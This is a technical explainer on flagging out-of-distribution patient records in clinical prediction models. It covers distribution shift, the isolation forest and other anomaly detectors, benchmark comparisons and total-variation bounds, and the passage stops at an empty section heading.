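# Outlier detection on patient representations: flagging records unlike a clinical model's training data

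## Patient representations and records outside the training data

Hospitals use clinical prediction models to estimate outcomes such as whether a patient will die during her stay or need a ventilator. Many of these models take their input from the electronic health record (EHR), which includes a patient's tests, vital signs, drugs, transfers and diagnoses. Developers fit a model to the records they have, and it may not work as well on other kinds of patients. Outlier detection is one way to address this problem. A program gives each new record an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the record is relative to the training data, and flags records that score above a fixed threshold. Staff can then treat the predictions for flagged records with more caution.

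The detector often works on a patient representation, the list of numbers that a trained model computes from a patient's record and uses as input for predictions. It is unsettled how useful these flags are. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) applied a model trained on Boston records to a hospital in Chicago. Their detector flagged 48% of test admissions there, compared with 9% in Boston. That could mean the model was poorly suited to half of the Chicago patients, or only that the Chicago staff keep fuller records.

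### From one admission to a predicted risk

The research database MIMIC-IV contains records from 2008 to 2019 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. Burkhart and colleagues turn an admission from this database into a sequence of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for one item in a fixed vocabulary. A start token comes first, then three tokens for race, ethnicity and sex, then two for age group and type of admission. The rest of the record follows in chronological order. A blood test takes two tokens, one for the kind of test and one for the decile of the result, meaning the tenth of the Boston training values into which it falls. A potassium level above 95% of those values becomes "potassium" followed by "top tenth". Vital signs, drug doses and bedside assessments are encoded the same way.

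This coding loses detail. For example, potassium measured in whole blood and in serum share a token, although the difference helps doctors tell a false alarm from a dangerous excess. Burkhart and colleagues were stricter about time. They added a test result to the sequence when it became available to staff, which could be hours after the blood was drawn. They left out diagnosis codes because the hospital finalizes them only after discharge. For prediction, they ended the sequence 24 hours after admission.

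The sequence then goes into an EHR foundation model, a large model trained on many records without outcome labels and then reused for several prediction tasks. Burkhart and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of a billion-parameter language model to predict each token from the tokens before it. No one has to label the data, because the right answer at each step is the next token in the record. To predict well, the model has to retain whatever information in the record helps forecast the next event. Its internal state after the last token of the first day is the woman's representation. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on the records of about five million New York patients, and their representations are each 768 numbers long. Any single number is unlikely to mean "blood pressure" or "age".

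A much simpler model turns the representation into a risk. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the representation z by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·z))

Fitting the regression means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the known outcomes of the training patients (1 for death, 0 for survival) as probable as possible. The foundation model itself does not change. Researchers call this approach linear probing. Burkhart and colleagues fitted four such regressions on the same representations, for death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, admission to intensive care and mechanical ventilation. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a particular task or a particular hospital's data.

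The anomaly detector, here an isolation forest, uses the same representation and scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the others. The risk and the anomaly score are computed separately, so either can be high when the other is low.

Researchers most often evaluate predicted risks with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.08, and three survivors had 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Of the six pairs of one patient who died and one survivor, the model ranks five correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk leaves it unchanged, though the risks themselves may then be badly wrong. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) predicted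 death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care in Boston. Their neural network reached an AUROC of 0.847, and a logistic regression on hand-made summaries of the record reached 0.835.

### How records come to differ from the training data

The training distribution is the population of records that the training data came from, including how often each kind of record occurs. In the example of the woman in Boston, it is adult admissions of at least a day at one hospital over about a decade. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the records the model receives in use. Here x is the record and y is the outcome, because the standard definitions of shift depend on which part changes.

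Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, so the mix of records changes but a given record implies the same risk as before. This happens, for example, when a hospital starts to admit more nursing-home residents, provided that an 85-year-old with given test results is at the same risk as before. Covariate shift seems to be the norm. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three intensive care datasets and found that 18 to 29 of 48 measured characteristics differed significantly between each pair. Some of these differences may be small, since significance tests on large cohorts also detect small differences.

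Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same record implies a different risk. One US hospital used an algorithm that raised alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), COVID-19 patients changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm. Earlier intervention can also cause concept shift, because fewer patients then deteriorate from the same physiological state. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) raises this possibility for its own planned move from Boston data to another site.

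A record that does not come from the training distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is near-OOD if it resembles the training data and far-OOD if it clearly does not. A 60-year-old is near-OOD for a model trained only on patients over 70, and a newborn is far-OOD for a model trained on adults. Researchers do not always define the two categories by clinical similarity. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) made near-OOD groups by splitting one intensive care dataset by age, sex or ethnicity, and treated any entirely different dataset as far-OOD. Under this rule, an adult in intensive care at another American hospital is far-OOD for a model trained on Boston data, while a young Boston patient is only near-OOD for a model trained on older ones, though a doctor might well disagree.

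Part of the explanation is that hospitals differ in how they record data, so records can change even when the patients and their illnesses stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by separating what staff could have measured from what they did measure. If the patients and their outcomes stay the same and only the timing and choice of measurements change, the distribution of observed records changes, and so does the risk associated with a given observed record. For the model, this amounts to covariate shift and concept shift at once.

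The effect can be large because doctors test sicker patients more often and order tests when they suspect something. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival. In 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A model trained where doctors order a test only when worried may therefore overestimate the risk of patients at a hospital that runs the test on everyone.

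It is less clear how much differences in recording harm a model's performance. Jeanselme and colleagues used weekends as a natural experiment, because Boston patients who went on to do well got fewer kinds of blood test after a weekend admission than similar patients did on weekdays. They trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, then tested both on the same weekend patients. Across seven ways of handling the timing of tests, the average gap between the two models was 0.011 to 0.020 on the C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for survival times. This gap is small and about as large as its standard deviation. Weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes, so the two groups differed in more than recording.

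Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found bigger losses in performance in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which followed 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of orders changed for two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). With each change, the AUROC for predicting death within two weeks fell in several patient groups, by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease. But the study detected no shift when two other hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive version.

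Hospitals also change their codes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) traced a major shift in the Boston data, and worse predictions of hospital death, to the replacement of one international list of diagnosis codes by its successor, even though they had merged both lists into common chapters to soften the change. The sequences of Burkhart and colleagues avoid this problem because they contain no diagnosis codes. However, they contain two tokens for every blood test, and the average first-day record had 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago.

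### Four questions about an unusual record

People discussing "outliers" and "OOD patients" tend to conflate four questions: whether a record is rare, whether it comes from another population, whether the prediction for it is wrong, and whether the cohort as a whole has changed. The answers to these questions often differ.

A record is rare if the training data contain few similar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift. For example, a Boston patient with a rare inherited disease is unusual but still comes from the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) warn that if an outcome is uncommon in the training data, a detector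 can mistakenly flag the patients who have it. Only 2.4% of admissions in the Boston training set ended in death, and those are the patients a mortality model is meant to identify.

A record from another population may not look any different from the training data. For example, a middle-aged Chicago patient with unremarkable tests could have a record much like a Boston patient's. Even when records do differ, their representations can hide the difference. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training data in the model's representations. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats. An EHR foundation model learns from a much broader task, so its representations should hide fewer differences, but they still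 keep only information that helped in training.

A doctor needs to know whether a prediction is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as separate problems. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a safety monitor should aim only to detect the model's errors. They brightened test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Nobody can say at which step the images become OOD. If a detector rejects the images brightened by one step, about four of every five predictions it discards are correct. The classifier also gets some of the unaltered images wrong, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of those predictions.

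The same mismatch can arise with patients. A record may be unusual only in items that don't affect the prediction, so the oddity is harmless. Errors are also harder to identify in risk predictions than in picture labels. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of death and she survives, her survival alone doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Checking it requires many patients with a predicted risk of 10%, to see whether about one in ten died.

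A cohort can change even when each patient in it resembles someone in the training data, for example if the proportion of patients over 80 doubles. To detect such changes, Subasri and colleagues ran a mortality model on an older and a newer batch of patients and tested statistically whether the two sets of outputs could have the same distribution. This method can be used before patients' outcomes are known. It found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it did find shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. Because it compares groups, the test does not identify which individual patients are a concern.

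### Thresholds, flagged shares and the two uses of AUROC

In the notation of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a detector flags a record x as OOD if its anomaly score f(x) is at least a threshold λ, and marks it as training-like otherwise. The flagged share is the fraction of a cohort that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of training-like records that it flags, and the true positive rate is the fraction of OOD records that it flags.

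If 900 of 1,000 admissions are training-like and 100 are OOD, a detector that flags 45 of the 900 and 80 of the 100 has a false positive rate of 5%, a true positive rate of 80% and a flagged share of 12.5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces any of these figures. In a working hospital, admissions aren't already labeled as training-like or OOD, so staff can directly measure only the flagged share.

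Authors choose which class counts as positive, so published false positive rates are easy to misread. Li and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly accepts 95% of training-like inputs. They treat those inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepted, the reverse of the usage above. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positive class leaves it unchanged as long as one also reverses the sign of the scores. AUROC also does not depend on a threshold, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how many false alarms it will get at the threshold it has chosen.

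AUROC can cause confusion because researchers use it to evaluate two different tasks. Ulmer and colleagues do both in one paper. When they predict death, the positive cases are patients who died and the score is the predicted risk. When they detect OOD patients, the positive cases are patients from outside the training population and the score is the model's uncertainty about its prediction. A detector's anomaly score can be used in place of that uncertainty. The AUROCs that Burkhart and colleagues report for Boston and Chicago measure outcome prediction, including those given separately for flagged and unflagged patients. The AUROC for predicting death and the AUROC for telling Chicago records from Boston records can't be calculated from each other, even if both are reported as 0.9.

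## How anomaly scores are computed from a representation

Burkhart and colleagues used an isolation forest, a detector that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as usually the first choice for anomaly detection. An isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate a record from the others. Unusual records are few and differ from the rest, so separating them usually takes fewer cuts. Most other detectors build a description of ordinary data and measure how far a record departs from it.

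### Counting random cuts

To build one tree, the program draws a random subsample of the training records (256 by default in *IsolationForest*, from the Python library scikit-learn). It picks one of the numbers in the representation at random and places a cut at a random point between that number's smallest and largest values in the subsample. Records below the cut go to the left branch and the others to the right. The program splits each branch the same way, choosing a new number and cut at random each time, until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A forest is a collection of such trees, each grown from a new subsample. Burkhart and colleagues grew 100 trees.

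To score a new patient, the program sends her representation down every tree and counts the cuts it passes before its branch ends. This count is the path length, h, and the score depends on E[h], its average over all trees. Lecture notes from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper in which isolating an ordinary point took 12 cuts and isolating an outlier took 4.

When each record consists of a single number, there is an exact formula for the average number of cuts, which Zheng and colleagues derived. Sort the training values. Each gap between neighboring values adds its own width, divided by the distance from the value in question to the far edge of the gap. Suppose five patients have potassium levels of 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 7.0. For the patient with 7.0, the sum is

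0.2/3.2 + 0.1/3.0 + 0.2/2.9 + 2.7/2.7 ≈ 1.2 cuts.

For the patient with 4.1, who has neighbors on both sides, it is

0.2/0.3 + 0.1/0.1 + 0.2/0.2 + 2.7/2.9 ≈ 3.6 cuts.

The difference comes from the wide gap between 4.3 and 7.0. The first cut has an 84% chance (2.7/3.2) of landing in this gap, and a cut there isolates the patient with 7.0 immediately.

All cuts lie inside the range of the subsample, so in the same example a new patient with a potassium of 9 would fall on the same side of every cut as the patient with 7.0 and get the same path length. A record far beyond the edge of the training data therefore gets the same score as one just past it.

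### From path length to score

Path lengths grow with the size of the subsample, so the algorithm divides them by a typical length for that size:

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the subsample size and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i. The quantity c(n) is the average number of steps in an unsuccessful search of a binary search tree with n entries, a structure that programs use to look up values by repeated comparison.

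For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(256) = 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A patient with a mean path of 6 cuts scores 2^(−6/10.2) = 0.67, and one with a mean path of 12 scores 2^(−12/10.2) = 0.44. According to the MATLAB documentation, the score approaches 1 as the mean path approaches 0, and 0.5 as the mean path approaches c(n).

A path length can reach 12 even though scikit-learn stops a tree of 256 records after eight levels, because the library adds an estimate of the missing cuts. If m training records remain where a patient's branch ends, scikit-learn adds c(m) to the path length. With 11 records left after eight levels, the path length is 8 + c(11) = 8 + 4.0, or about 12. Without this addition, no score could fall below 0.58.

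A hundred trees, each built on 256 records, use at most 25,600 records, less than 9% of the 289,677 admissions in the Boston training set. Small subsamples help the method because in the full data, ordinary records lie close to an unusual one, and separating them takes more cuts.

### Choosing a cut-off

The scores only rank the patients, so the developer has to choose a cut-off for flagging. The default in scikit-learn is 0.5. A record scores above 0.5 if its mean path is shorter than c(n), meaning that random cuts isolated it sooner than is typical for a tree of that size. The score is not a probability, so 0.5 does not mean an even chance that the record is OOD. A mean path of 10.5 gives a score of 0.49 and a mean path of 10.0 gives 0.51, so a difference of half a cut can determine whether a patient is flagged.

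With this rule, the number of training patients the forest flags depends on the shape of the data, so it can't be known in advance. The alternative is to fix an expected outlier rate, which scikit-learn calls "contamination". If a developer sets it to 0.05, the library chooses the cut-off that flags 5% of the training records, even if the training patients are all much alike. A flag then means only that a record would rank among the most unusual 5% of the training set. The default was a fixed rate of 0.1 until version 0.22, so the same code can flag different patients depending on the version of the library.

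Whether the cut-off comes from a preset flagging rate or is a chosen score, it is fixed on the training data and stays the same at another hospital, where any share of records could be flagged. The forest that Burkhart and colleagues trained flagged 27,941 of the Boston training admissions, or 9.6%. A preset rate would probably have produced a rounder percentage, so they most likely set the cut-off on the score itself, for example at 0.5.

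### Where isolation forests go wrong

Each cut in a standard isolation forest tests a single number, so on a two-dimensional plot every cut is horizontal or vertical. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) showed how this distorts the scores. For points drawn from a round cloud centered on (0, 0), the score should depend only on distance from the center, but the map of scores had bands of low values along both axes. Cuts cluster where the data are dense, and each one extends into regions with hardly any data. A point near (4, 0) therefore lies among many more cuts than a point near (3, 3) and gets a lower score, although both are well outside the cloud.

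With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed and produced "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. Something similar could happen with patients. Suppose the training patients are either young with healthy kidneys or old with poor kidneys. A young patient with failing kidneys has an age and a kidney test result that are each common in the training data, so the forest may score her as normal even though no training patient combined the two.

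Hariri and colleagues fixed this by making cuts at random slopes, which did not appreciably increase computing time. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) adds control over the directions of the cuts. Making more cuts perpendicular to an axis isolates records with unusual values on that axis sooner. Sloped cuts seem a better fit for patient representations than the cuts on a single number that Burkhart and colleagues used, because foundation model training does not align clinical differences with single numbers in the representation.

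Isolation forests are also weak on records that lie between groups. Zheng and colleagues compared them mathematically with nearest-neighbor scores and found them less sensitive to such "central" anomalies. For example, if the ordinary values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 17, 18, 19 and 20 and the odd value is 10, their formula gives an average of 2.7 cuts to isolate the 10 and 3.1 to isolate the 0, an ordinary value at the edge. A value in the middle always needs at least one cut on each side. The distance to the nearest neighbor separates the two much more clearly, at 7 for the 10 and 1 for the 0.

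High-dimensional representations are a further problem. A path contains at most eight cuts, so 100 trees apply at most 800 cuts to any one patient. If her representation has 768 numbers, as in the six models that Pang and colleagues compared, each number is tested about once in the whole forest. Suppose she is ordinary in 767 numbers and extreme in one. In the single tree that tests the extreme number, her path might drop from 12 to 4. Her mean path would then fall by only 0.08, raising her score from 0.444 to 0.446. The forest can pick up a difference only if it affects many of the numbers. Learned representations tend to spread information over many numbers, but they may not do so for a particular kind of patient.

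### Distances to the training patients

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation z is from the average training patient, in a way that takes account of how the numbers vary together:

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the training representations and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together. Blood urea and creatinine, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A patient with 2 on both tests has a distance of 2.1, while a patient with 2 on one and −2 on the other has a distance of 8.9, although each value on its own is equally common.

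The formula treats the training patients as one elliptical cloud. If they form two separate groups, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a record at the mean gets the lowest possible score. The matrix Σ is also hard to estimate in many dimensions. For a representation of 768 numbers, it has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer patients than numbers. For this reason, Min Lu and Hemant Ishwaran had to leave the Mahalanobis score out of their tests on five cancer datasets in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026). One of these datasets had 629 measurements of gene activity for each of 116 patients. Even when the inverse exists, it magnifies tiny departures in directions where the training patients hardly vary.

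The term "Mahalanobis distance" sometimes refers to a distance whose matrix is learned from patients' outcomes, so that patients with the same outcome end up close together. Li, Shukla and colleagues used this version in *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records* (2025) to search the records of two US medical centers for similar patients, and found that it frequently outperformed straight-line distance. Their result shows that the choice of distance matters for patient representations, but it provides little evidence about the unsupervised version above, which uses no outcomes.

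The nearest-neighbor score needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training patient,

d_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖,

or, in a common variant, the average distance to the k closest. A record between two groups gets a high score, as it should. The choice of k matters, however. If the training data contain ten similar patients with a rare disease, an eleventh such patient looks ordinary with k = 5 and unusual with k = 50. Zheng and colleagues describe the isolation forest as better at adapting to the data without such tuning. The units matter too. A number that varies widely dominates a straight-line distance, whereas rescaling one of the numbers makes no difference to an isolation forest.

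Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If the 768 numbers in a representation were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen patients would be about 39 units apart, and that distance would vary by only about 1 from pair to pair. The effect is milder in real representations because their numbers are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

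Local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts the nearest-neighbor idea for groups that are more or less spread out. It first computes a density for each record:

density(z) = 1 / (average reachability distance from z to its k nearest neighbors)

LOF(z) = (average density of those neighbors) / density(z)

The reachability distance from z to a neighbor is the larger of two distances, the one from z to the neighbor and the one from the neighbor to its own k-th nearest neighbor. This keeps the score stable inside tight clusters. Suppose that patients after routine surgery are typically 0.5 apart and patients in intensive care 3 apart. A record 3 units from the surgical patients has a density of 1/3, and its neighbors have a density of 2, so its LOF is 6. A record 3 units from the intensive care patients has a normal LOF of about 1. The plain nearest-neighbor score would be 3 for both. LOF's weakness is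 that it is purely relative, so a new record can score as normal because its nearest training patients are themselves isolated.

### Reconstruction error and density

An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The developer trains it to keep the rebuilding error small on the training patients. The anomaly score of a new record x with m numbers is its own error,

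error(x) = (1/m) Σ (x_j − x′_j)²,

where x′ is the rebuilt version. The network learns the regularities of the training data, for instance that urea and creatinine rise together, and uses them to save space. A record that breaks these regularities should come back distorted.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can flag unusual patients only if the network compresses each record into a short enough list of numbers. If the list is too long, the network can copy any input, and the error is small for everyone. Even a narrow network can reproduce strange records. For example, one without nonlinear steps learns a flat plane through the data and perfectly rebuilds any point on that plane, however far the point is from every training patient. Li, Shukla and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for each of five kinds of autoencoder, with lists between 2% and 75% of the input's length,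 and the learning rate alone significantly affected how well they could find similar patients. A developer looking for outliers has no labeled cases for choosing these settings.

Density models estimate how probable each representation is under the training distribution, p(z), and use −log p(z) as the score. A Gaussian mixture does this with several elliptical clouds in place of the single one behind the Mahalanobis distance. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It is a neural network T that one can run in both directions, trained to turn the training representations into points from a standard bell curve in as many dimensions. The density of a representation then follows from where it lands:

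log p(z) = log N(T(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|

N is the normal density with mean 0 and covariance I, the identity matrix. J is the matrix of T's derivatives, and its determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around z. If z is a single number and T(z) = (z − μ)/σ, the formula is the ordinary normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

In many dimensions, a point can have high density without being typical of the data. For example, nearly all points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions lie about 28 units from the center, even though the density is highest at the center. A record at the center would differ from every training patient and still get the lowest anomaly score, whether the score is based on density or Mahalanobis distance. Scores based on the likelihood of a record's sequence of events come from the foundation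 model's own predictions, so they need no representation.

### What the representation leaves out

All the detectors above take a representation as given. Each one gives the same score to any two records with the same representation, so it cannot use information that the earlier steps discarded.

Some of the loss occurs before the model runs. Burkhart and colleagues coded test results by tenths, so a patient whose potassium is barely in the top tenth and one whose potassium is higher than any in the Boston data produce the same sequence if the rest of their records match. Li, Shukla and colleagues replaced the most extreme 1% of values with less extreme ones and dropped drugs and procedures that fewer than 1% of patients had. These steps make sense for finding similar patients, but they hurt outlier detection because they remove some of the most unusual features of a record.

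The next choice is which layer's output to use. Each layer of the foundation model produces a new list of numbers for every token. The early layers' output stays closer to the individual items in the record. The last layers mostly retain what the model needs for its prediction, and fine-tuning on an outcome such as death makes them more specific to that outcome. They may therefore be the worst layers for detecting a kind of patient the model has never learned about.

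Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured an extreme case of a model's output losing information that marks unfamiliar rows. They tested TabPFN, a foundation model that uses a set of labeled table rows to predict the labels of new rows without further training, on non-medical tables. The task was to detect rows from a class that was missing from the labeled set. On a table of recorded gestures, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.177, far below chance, because the model was more confident about rows from the missing class than about many rows from known classes. The distance to the nearest labeled rows, computed on the table's columns, had an AUROC of 0.867, so the input did contain information that marked the new class.

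Developers also have to turn the lists in a layer, one per token, into a single representation. They can take the list for the last token, which may reflect recent events more than early ones, or average over all tokens, which makes the result sensitive to the length of the record. If the lists for separate tokens were independent, an average over 405 tokens (the mean first-day record in Chicago) would scatter only about half as widely as an average over 97 (the mean in Boston). Two hospitals with identical patients could then produce clouds of different widths because one keeps longer records. Burkhart and colleagues also cut off sequences at 1,024 tokens, so no detector can respond to the removed tokens.

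No choice of layer or pooling helps detect pure concept shift. As Lu and Ishwaran point out, this kind of shift cannot be seen in the records, so a detector would need outcomes from the new hospital to find it.

### Choosing a detector for tables

There is no consensus on which detector to use, partly because until recently researchers mostly tested them on ADBench, a poor benchmark of 57 datasets from 2022. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) concluded that ADBench's outliers mostly look like random noise added to every column. This explains why the simple nearest-neighbor score came second there, ahead of many newer methods. They built a collection of 2,446 datasets with more varied outliers and ran 14 detectors on all of them. In 790 of the datasets the outliers are real-world events such as fraud and equipment failures, in 856 they are rows from a minority class, and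 the other 800 datasets are synthetic.

For each dataset, Ding and colleagues ranked the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector puts true outliers at the top of its list. A rank of 1 is best, and a detector that performed like the others would average 7.5.

| Detector | How it scores a record | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | ready-trained foundation model for outlier detection | 4.84 |
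| EGMM | ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | error in predicting each column from the others | 5.22 |
| Local outlier factor | density compared with the neighbors' density | 6.20 |
| Nearest neighbors | distance to the closest training records | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | number of random cuts | 9.56 |

The isolation forest came twelfth, ahead of only two deep-learning methods. Its rank varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so it did well on some. On the project's online leaderboard, *MacrOData*, which also ranks the detectors by AUROC, it is eleventh with an average rank of 8.80, and EGMM is first. However, the forest's results depend little on its settings, which is useful in a hospital, where there are no labeled outliers to tune a detector on.

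It isn't clear how far these rankings apply to patient representations. Ding and colleagues kept only datasets in which a classifier trained on labeled examples could separate the outliers with an AUROC of at least 0.6, so the columns contained at least some information that distinguished them. A representation may contain no such information about a new kind of patient. Most of the columns were also measured quantities, whereas a representation has hundreds of learned numbers without individual meaning. TabPFN-OD would need a separate prediction for each of them. The results are still a good reason to try at least a Gaussian mixture or LOF alongside the isolation forest. If the detectors pick out different patients as unusual, the flag depends heavily on which detector is used.

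Wu and colleagues studied a problem closer to the hospital case. They distinguish new classes, which a detector should catch, from new "entities", such as a new seller on a marketplace, which it should accept. Most benchmarks split the data at random, so rows from every seller appear in both the training and the test data. When Wu and colleagues instead tested on ordinary rows from new entities, the AUROC of all eight detectors they tried fell by 0.05 to 0.16. On the gesture table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 for the unknown class, and 0.51 for known classes from new entities. The nearest-neighbor distance caught the unknown class well but also flagged new entities.

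They create artificial new entities by removing some of the known entities from the labeled set, scoring them against the rest, and using those scores as the reference for ordinary rows from a new entity. On 14 tables this beat 16 existing detectors, and its AUROC was 0.074 higher than that of a nearest-neighbor score tuned to tolerate new entities. A developer with records from ten hospitals could leave out one hospital at a time and set the cut-off from the scores of its ordinary patients. The method assumes that new entities resemble the ones left out, so it can't help much if all the records come from one hospital. Leaving out a ward or a year would show how much records vary within that hospital, which may be far less than they vary between hospitals.

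A different approach ignores unusual values in variables that don't matter for the prediction. Lu and Ishwaran start with a random forest, a set of decision trees trained on known outcomes. Each tree consists of rules such as "age over 70 and creatinine above 2". They drop one condition from a rule at a time, and count its variable as important if the patients who then fit the rule have different outcomes from those who fit it before. The method compares a new patient with the training patients who repeatedly fit the rules she meets when one condition is dropped. Her score is her average distance to this group, using only the important variables and weighting them by importance.

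In a simulation where only 5 of 20 variables affected the outcome, one version of this score had the best average rank at every size of shift. On 61 real datasets, the results depended on the kind of anomaly. When Lu and Ishwaran distorted the extremes of single variables, isolation forests and other classical detectors did better than their method. Their method did best when they changed the relationships between variables. However, they introduced the anomalies only in the variables that best predicted the outcome, which favors a detector that uses only such variables.

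In a logistic regression on a representation z, as in Boston and Chicago, the predicted risk depends only on w·z, where w is the weight vector. A patient's z can therefore move far in directions perpendicular to w without changing her predicted risk, though her isolation forest score may rise a lot. A detector that ignored these movements would raise fewer irrelevant flags. It could also miss important ones, because training can only show that a variable matters if it varied in the training data. If no patient in the training set was pregnant, the forest has no rule about pregnancy and the score doesn't depend on it. The first pregnant patient may then get no flag, even though blood values that are normal for her differ from everyone else's.

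## What a flagged share proves

Let a be the share of patients a detector flags at the hospital that supplied the training data, and let b be the share it flags in a shifted cohort, a group of patients from another hospital, period or population. The forest that Burkhart and colleagues trained flagged 7,811 of 90,240 test admissions in Boston and 26,074 of 53,991 in Chicago, so a = 0.087 and b = 0.483. Two lower bounds follow from a and b, regardless of how the detector works.

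### How far apart the two populations are

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe it equivalently as the fraction of probability mass one would have to change in P to make it match Q. "The detector flags the record" is one of the events A, so the gap between its two probabilities cannot exceed the maximum:

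TV ≥ b − a = 0.483 − 0.087 = 0.40

At least 40% of the Boston distribution would therefore have to change before it matched Chicago's. Sampling error hardly matters with cohorts this large. The standard error of the gap is √(a(1−a)/m + b(1−b)/n) = 0.002, where m and n are the numbers of admissions, so a 95% lower bound is still 0.39. That bound is slightly optimistic because it treats admissions as independent, and some patients come in more than once. The developer must also fix the threshold before looking at the two test cohorts, because reporting the largest gap from many thresholds would overstate the distance.

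The true total variation distance may be much larger than 0.40. Michel and Näf point out that reducing data to a single number can never increase this distance. A detector reduces each record to a representation, then to an anomaly score, then to a flag, and each step can hide part of the difference.

They give an example in which a badly chosen cutoff hides the difference between two distributions, P and Q. Q matches P except that 1% of its points come from a separate cluster. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and applied it to 10,000 points from each. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier assigned nearly equal numbers to Q, 4,879 points from P and 4,850 from Q. With a cutoff of 0.7, the counts were 13 and 75, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0009). A hospital that finds a equal to b has therefore not shown that the two populations are the same.

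If a given record implies the same risk at both hospitals, the model's Brier scores at the two hospitals cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. This is because the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so each patient adds between 0 and 1 to it before averaging. An upper limit on the distance would therefore also be an upper limit on the harm. But b − a is a lower limit on the distance, so it doesn't limit the harm in this way, and a gap of 0.40 is compatible with no loss of accuracy.

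### How many patients must be new

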